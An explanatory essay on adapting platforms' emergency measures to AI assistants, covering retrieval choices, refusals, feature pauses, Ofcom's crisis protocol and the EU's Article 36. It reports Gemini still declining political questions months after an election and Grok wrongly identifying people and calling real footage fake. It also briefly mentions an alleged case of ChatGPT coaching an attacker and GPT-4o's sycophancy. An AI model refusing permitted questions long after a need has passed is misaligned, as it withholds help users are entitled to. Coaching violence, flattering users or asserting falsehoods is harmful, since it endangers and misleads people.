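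A more serious allegation appeared in September 2026, when the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were the attacker's conversations, suggesting that ChatGPT had coached her. *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) pointed out that the magazine did not disclose its sources. If the conversations are genuine, the assistant's answers failed before anyone had to decide whether to call the police, and a better rule for when to call them would have addressed only part of the problem. The police have the transcripts, and Eby expects a public inquiry to release their contents.

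## Which emergency measures carry over to AI assistants

Most of the platforms' emergency measures changed how posts spread between users or which posts a user saw first. A private conversation with an assistant has no posts to spread or rank, so some of these measures don't apply. Others could work better than they did in a feed, because the company controls the assistant's whole answer, not just the order in which content appears.

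| Measure in a feed | What it acted on | Nearest counterpart in an assistant | Does the mechanism survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing reshares | Chains of users passing a post on | None in a private chat; limits on replies that an assistant posts publicly | Only in public |
| Boosting authorities | The order of posts | More weight for official sources in retrieval | Yes, and it is stronger |
| Removing repeat offenders | Accounts and Pages | Leaving unreliable sites out of retrieval | Yes, for pages the assistant finds itself |
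| Labels | How readers judge someone else's post | A date, sources and stated doubts in the answer | Partly |
| Friction before sharing | The user's decision to share | A compulsory search before answering | Yes, though it delays the software instead of the user |
| Removing posts | What anyone could see | Refusing to answer | Partly, at a higher cost |
| Pausing live video | A feature that is hard to moderate | Pausing a feature such as identifying people in footage | Yes |
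| Extra staff | A queue of posts | Checking the answers to the most common questions | Yes |

### Slowing spread

WhatsApp's forwarding limit and Facebook's demotion of deep reshares slowed content as it passed from person to person. These measures don't carry over to an assistant's private answers, because each answer goes to only one person. If the user pastes an answer into a group chat, only the messaging service can slow its spread from there.

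Grok is different because it also replies in public on X. During an attack, X could show Grok's answer only to the person who asked, or keep its replies out of other people's recommendations. Neither step requires anyone to judge whether a claim is true. The first seems better because the person who asked still gets help, and strangers are less likely to use a mistake as evidence against someone. But it would also hide useful replies from bystanders, such as the ones that cited professional fact-checks during the war in Iran.

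Companies have one content-agnostic measure for private assistants, which is to make them search the web before answering any question about the affected place or people, whatever the question claims. This overrides the router that normally decides which questions need a search, and it would probably have prevented ChatGPT from denying that American forces had captured Nicolás Maduro. It helps little if the search finds only rumours.

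### Choosing the sources

Favoring official sources has a much larger effect in an assistant than on a platform, because an assistant can base its whole answer on a health agency's page, while platform users can scroll past the agency's boosted post. In Fadurudeen's weather test, the model stopped giving false reassurance when it received the official alerts, which suggests how large the effect can be.

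That strength makes the choice of authorities more important. Any list has to allow for governments that incite violence, as in Ethiopia, and for accurate news stories that mislead. Officials can also be wrong, sometimes because they used AI themselves. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes one case, after Hurricane Isaias hit the US Gulf Coast in October. A county emergency manager used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where a burst of high winds might threaten the Alabama coast, and published it to get local people to focus on the risk. The graphic was meteorologically inaccurate. An assistant that trusted every official page would have passed the error on to residents.

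One remedy is to trust each authority only on its own subject. The county would count as the best source on its road closures, and the National Weather Service on wind.

The county manager's case is probably not unusual. Bittle reports that most emergency agencies bar employees from using generative AI, but that experts think its use is already pervasive in state and local disaster departments. Hundreds of companies sell AI tools to emergency managers. These companies have a real problem to solve, because officials often write alerts in jargon and leave out information the public needs.

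AI could help word alerts without supplying the facts. An official would enter the place, the time and the action required, software would turn them into plain sentences, and the official would approve the result. An assistant that explains an existing alert needs a similar safeguard. A summary that changes "leave now" to "consider leaving" is easier to read but more dangerous. The assistant could avoid this by showing the original instruction word for word above its explanation.

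An AI company can leave unreliable sites out of retrieval, much as Facebook penalized repeat offenders, and can likewise draw up the list in advance. Giving little weight to sites registered in the past few days would also catch some unreliable sites that are too new to be on the list. Neither filter covers text that a user pastes in, as happened with the false name of the Bondi Beach rescuer, so the assistant has to treat such text as a claim to check.

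### Labels and hedges

An assistant writes its own answers, so it can change the answer itself instead of attaching a warning label, as platforms do with users' posts. A good answer after an attack might begin, "As of 4:20 p.m., police have not named a suspect." It would then cite the police statement and mention that a name circulating online is unconfirmed, without repeating the name.

This information belongs in the first sentence. In the tests of assistants, a citation or a general disclaimer did not indicate that the answer was right.

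The time of an answer matters more than the time of a post in a feed, because an answer stays on the screen, while a feed replaces old posts when the user refreshes it. Someone who asked at 3 p.m. whether a bridge was open may look at the same reply at 6 p.m., after the river has risen. The assistant could tell the user to ask again before setting out, or the app could mark answers about the emergency as out of date after an hour.

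### Refusing to answer and pausing features

Removing a post keeps it from everyone, including people who weren't looking for it, while refusing to answer affects only the person who asked, who still wants to know. If the assistant won't discuss a suspect's name, the user may search for it on X, where the rumour is circulating. The user is less likely to do so if the assistant explains what officials have confirmed and where they will publish more.

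Pausing a feature carries over better. YouTube switched off searches for the newest uploads after the Christchurch attack. An assistant's maker could similarly stop it, temporarily, from identifying people in footage or "enhancing" a blurred photograph of a suspect. Grok made serious mistakes in both tasks, and such mistakes can direct a crowd towards an innocent person.

A complete pause on identifying people in pictures is easy to enforce, but it also stops someone from asking about an old family photograph. Limiting the pause to pictures of the attack would avoid this, but software would have to recognize those pictures, which is hard when they are new. Facebook's limit on election-related live videos also restricted many ordinary videos for a similar reason. For a day or two, the complete pause is probably better, because few people urgently need software to name a stranger.

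It is harder to decide whether an assistant should answer questions about where a video was filmed. Wrong answers led people to dismiss real footage from Iran, but a correct answer can show that a video is old before it starts a panic. The assistant could keep answering these questions and decline only when it finds no independent match for the video.

### One answer, repeated

In a feed, a false post may appear near a correction and readers can object underneath it, but a private answer from an AI assistant has no replies or Community Notes. Users got Grok to correct its account of the Bondi rescuer partly because they could see the mistake and keep challenging it. If ChatGPT had made the same mistake in a thousand private chats, each user would have had to discover it alone.

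The mistakes also cluster. Tests average errors over many different questions, but in a flood 100,000 people may ask whether the same bridge is open. If the assistant relies on one outdated page, it could misinform nearly all of them until the page changes, even if its error rate in tests is only 5%. An average measured on ordinary news is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate in the worst hour of an emergency.

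The same concentration makes repairs faster. Staff can correct the source or add a sentence to the standing instructions, and the change applies to every later conversation. Every half hour, they could also check the answers to the 200 most common questions about an event, which is far less work than reviewing millions of different posts. They would have to ask each question in several wordings and languages, though, because the answers can vary, as Grok's did about the Bondi rescuer.

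Fixing the assistant doesn't reach people who have already read the wrong answer and left. If the company still has those conversations, it could find the wrong replies and send those users a correction. Some users would object to having their private chats searched. The search would be easier to defend if it looked only for one false statement in the assistant's replies and no person read the chats.

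### What developers have tried

Developers first tried redirection on a large scale during the 2024 elections. When Americans asked ChatGPT how to vote, it referred them to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. OpenAI counted about a million such responses in the month before the presidential election. When people asked for results on Election Day and the day after, ChatGPT told them to check news organizations such as the Associated Press, in about 2 million responses. Anthropic showed American users of Claude a link to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide. It explained that it didn't train Claude often enough to provide current election details and that Claude could invent them. Google had Gemini decline to answer many election questions.

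OpenAI's counts have the same weakness as platforms' counts of deleted posts. They don't show how many people followed the advice, or how many would otherwise have received a wrong answer. An election is also an easier case than an attack. Everyone knows the date of an election in advance and an official site already has the answers, but after an attack there may be nothing to link to for hours.

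Google's restriction shows why companies need to plan how they will lift emergency measures. In March 2025, four months after the American election, TechCrunch found that Gemini was still declining political questions that rival assistants answered.

Helpline prompts are the AI assistant feature most like a platform's panel of official information. ChatGPT suggests local crisis services to people who seem to be at risk. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a banner for Claude's app that appears when software detects signs of suicide risk and directs the user to a helpline. People write the banner's text in advance, so the model can't invent the phone number, as it could in a generated reply. The app could use the same kind of banner to show an official flood or evacuation warning to everyone in the affected district, whatever they had asked about. This warning banner would be worth building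 before a more elaborate change to retrieval.

Developers use human escalation mainly when one person may be in danger or may hurt others, as with OpenAI's alerts to parents and its referrals to the police. In a flood or a riot, escalation would be more useful for checking the assistant's answers. If staff noticed thousands of people asking about the same unconfirmed name, they could ask the police whether it was false, without passing on anyone's conversation.

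The quickest tool for breaking news is the set of standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Anthropic publishes these for Claude's apps, and versions from 2025 told Claude not to confirm or deny claims about events after its training data ended if it couldn't search. That rule targets replies like ChatGPT's "That didn't happen." Claude's constitution also requires Claude to point people to emergency services or basic safety information in life-threatening situations, even when a business has limited it to other subjects. Any emergency rule that makes an assistant decline more questions should keep that requirement in place.

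### When declining is worth it

Suppose an assistant receives 2 million questions about an attack in one day, and 10% of them contain a false premise. The assistant gets 50% of the false-premise questions wrong and 5% of the sound ones. All the numbers in this example are invented, but these two error rates are within the ranges that Suzgun and colleagues found. The company considers a rule that would prevent 60% of the errors on false-premise questions but would also decline 5% of the sound questions that the assistant would have answered correctly.

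| | Sound questions | False-premise questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,800,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Wrong answers without the rule | 90,000 | 100,000 | 190,000 |
| Wrong answers the rule prevents | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Good answers the rule withholds | 85,500 | 0 | 85,500 |

The rule withholds 85,500 good answers and prevents 60,000 wrong ones, leaving 130,000 wrong answers. It is worthwhile if a wrong answer does, on average, more than about 1.4 times as much harm as withholding a good one.

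Whether an assistant should withhold an answer during an emergency depends on the question. Withholding is easy to justify when a user asks who carried out an attack, because if the assistant names an innocent man, someone may go to his house, while a user who gets no name can wait for the police. The assistant should never withhold first aid advice, such as how to stop heavy bleeding, because someone could die without it and such questions rarely rest on rumours.

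The company can therefore do better by applying the rule only to questions about who the attacker was. Suppose these make up 400,000 of the 2 million questions, and 35% of them contain a false premise. The rule then prevents 42,000 wrong answers (140,000 × 0.5 × 0.6) and withholds 12,350 good ones (260,000 × 0.95 × 0.05). That is 70% of the wrong answers it would prevent if applied to every question, and 14% of the good answers it would withhold.

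The balance also shifts with the share of false premises, *p*. For 2 million questions of all kinds:

wrong answers prevented = 2,000,000 × *p* × 0.5 × 0.6

good answers withheld = 2,000,000 × (1 − *p*) × 0.95 × 0.05

The two are equal when *p* is about 13.7%. On a quiet day, when *p* might be 1%, the rule would prevent 6,000 wrong answers but withhold about 94,000 good ones, so it would be a bad permanent policy for almost any subject.

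If fact-checks also reduce the error rate on false-premise questions from 50% to 20% by the third day, with *p* still at 10%, the rule prevents only 24,000 wrong answers while still withholding 85,500 good ones. A company could estimate both rates from a sample of questions and switch the rule off when it withholds too many good answers for each wrong one it prevents.

The calculation assumes that people get nothing useful when the assistant declines to answer. If the assistant instead gives the confirmed facts and a link to the official page, many of those 85,500 people will get most of what they need.

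### Ofcom's crisis protocol

Developers could start with Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) as a model for organizing these measures. Ofcom counts an event as a crisis only if it is exceptional and seriously threatens people's safety in the UK. The threat must also be highly likely to have come from, or to cause, a significant increase in certain illegal content or content harmful to children on the service. The event can be local, or overseas if it endangers people in the UK.

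Each provider prepares a written plan and chooses its own indicators of a crisis. Ofcom suggests using information from the police, civil contingency bodies, news reports and other services, along with internal signs such as a jump in complaints. It sets no universal threshold for a "significant increase", because services start from very different levels. Once a provider decides that a crisis is happening or likely, it assembles a response team with enough senior people to decide quickly. Large services also open a dedicated channel for the police to contact them.

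The provider reviews its response when the crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first. It records the key decisions and considers whether the plan worked. Ofcom can request this review, but the provider doesn't have to publish it. Anything that lasts longer than 90 days should become part of normal operations.

Preparation is cheap for a large service. Ofcom's estimates add up to about £14,000 to £47,000 for writing the plan, training the team, setting up the police channel and reviewing one crisis. That excludes the cost of taking moderators off other work during the crisis.

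Some of the organizations Ofcom consulted wanted stricter rules. Demos, a British think tank, proposed an eight-hour deadline, citing research that found the most harmful material at the very start of a crisis. Ofcom asks for action "as soon as reasonably practicable". That leaves room for judgement, but it would also make it hard to prove that a company had been too slow, even if it took a week to activate its crisis protocol, as Meta did after the Southport attack.

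The measures came into force on 2 November 2026, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running record of the Act. They are recommendations. The *Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) from DSIT, the government department responsible for the Act, explains that a provider can use other methods if it can show that those methods are equally effective. A provider that follows the codes counts as complying with the corresponding duties. Ignoring the codes doesn't itself break the law, but courts must take them into account where relevant.

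Most conversations with assistants fall outside the protocol, which applies only to user-to-user services. DSIT describes these as services where one user may encounter content that another user has created, uploaded or shared, and a private exchange with ChatGPT doesn't fit that description. Ofcom accepts that some generative AI services may function as user-to-user services and would then have to be assessed like any other. A feature for sharing conversations with other users might qualify. Searching the web wouldn't bring an assistant under the protocol, because Ofcom left search services out of the measures, citing limited evidence that they amplify harmful material in a crisis.

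Grok posts on X, which is clearly a user-to-user service, but the protocol still wouldn't cover most of Grok's known failures in emergencies, because telling people that a real video is fake is usually legal. Ofcom said it couldn't extend the measures to legal misinformation, or to natural disasters and pandemics with no direct link to illegal content or content harmful to children. A false answer about a flooded road is therefore outside the protocol because of both the kind of service and the kind of content.

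That may change. Reed Smith reports that in October 2026 Ofcom reviewed which kinds of content the law should treat as harmful to children and didn't recommend adding AI chatbot content, because new legislation may deal with it. An assistant's maker doesn't have to wait for a law. The parts about indicators, a response team and a written review would work for a private assistant almost unchanged.

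### The European Union's approach

The EU's Digital Services Act defines a crisis more broadly. Under Article 36, which Ofcom quotes, a crisis involves "a serious threat to public security or public health" in the Union or significant parts of it. A pandemic would qualify even without a rise in illegal posts, but a flood confined to one valley probably wouldn't.

The two systems also differ in who makes the decision. In the UK, each provider decides whether it faces a crisis. Ofcom rejected a central body because none has round-the-clock access to services' internal data. In the EU, the European Commission can require the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce their part in a crisis, after a recommendation from a board of national regulators. The requirement lasts up to three months at first. The Act also provides for voluntary crisis protocols, which can include displaying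 official information prominently.

These powers apply to services that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An assistant comes under Article 36 only if the Commission designates it, or its search function, as such a service. The British approach is likely to be faster in a sudden attack because a company can act without waiting for a regulator. The EU's approach works better when a company has the evidence but prefers not to act.

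### Switching the measures on and off

An assistant's maker can watch for two signs of an emergency, a surge in demand for information and a shortage of verified facts. Demand shows up as a sudden rise in questions about the same place, person or event. Verified facts are probably scarce when searches return few independent sources, when most of the pages are less than an hour old, or when they contradict each other. Emergency measures should start when both signs are present, such as when thousands of people ask about a name that no reliable source has published. A World Cup final shouldn't trigger them, because demand is huge but the score is easy to verify.

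An official evacuation order or police alert should be enough on its own to trigger emergency measures, because people may need help before many of them have asked. If the system looks for emergencies by counting only questions in English, it will detect a flood in northern India late.

Measures that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as compulsory searches and visible times on answers, can start automatically. A person on duty should approve any rule that makes the assistant decline more questions, and more senior staff should approve a pause that affects everyone. Ofcom rejected a formal system of crisis levels because it might add complexity and delay. A company that needed a meeting to choose a level could have the same problem, which it can avoid by deciding in advance who can switch on each measure.

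Companies can deploy emergency measures faster if they prepare them in advance. After OpenAI recognized that GPT-4o was sycophantic, it needed hours to edit the model's instructions, but an instruction written and tested beforehand could go out within minutes.

Each measure should apply only to the affected event and should lapse after a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, unless someone renews it and writes down why. Without a time limit, a company can still be declining questions months later, as Google was. But the danger may not have passed when the time runs out, as Facebook found when it had to restore election measures after the Capitol riot. Staff should keep a lapsed measure ready to restore and look ahead to dates when the danger may return, such as a suspect's first court appearance.

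To decide when to end an emergency rule, staff could ask the public version of the assistant a fixed set of questions about the event every hour, including some with false premises. If the answers stay accurate when the rule is turned off for a small share of these tests, the rule is no longer making much difference. This would be better evidence than a fall in complaints, because users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain. Staff could also use the tests to detect a measure that was switched on but wasn't working, as happened with Facebook's demotion system.

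The company should also save the assistant's answers from the first hours, with the time of each answer and the sources used. Nobody can grade them that night, but outside researchers could a week later, when the police have named the suspect and the council has published which roads were closed.
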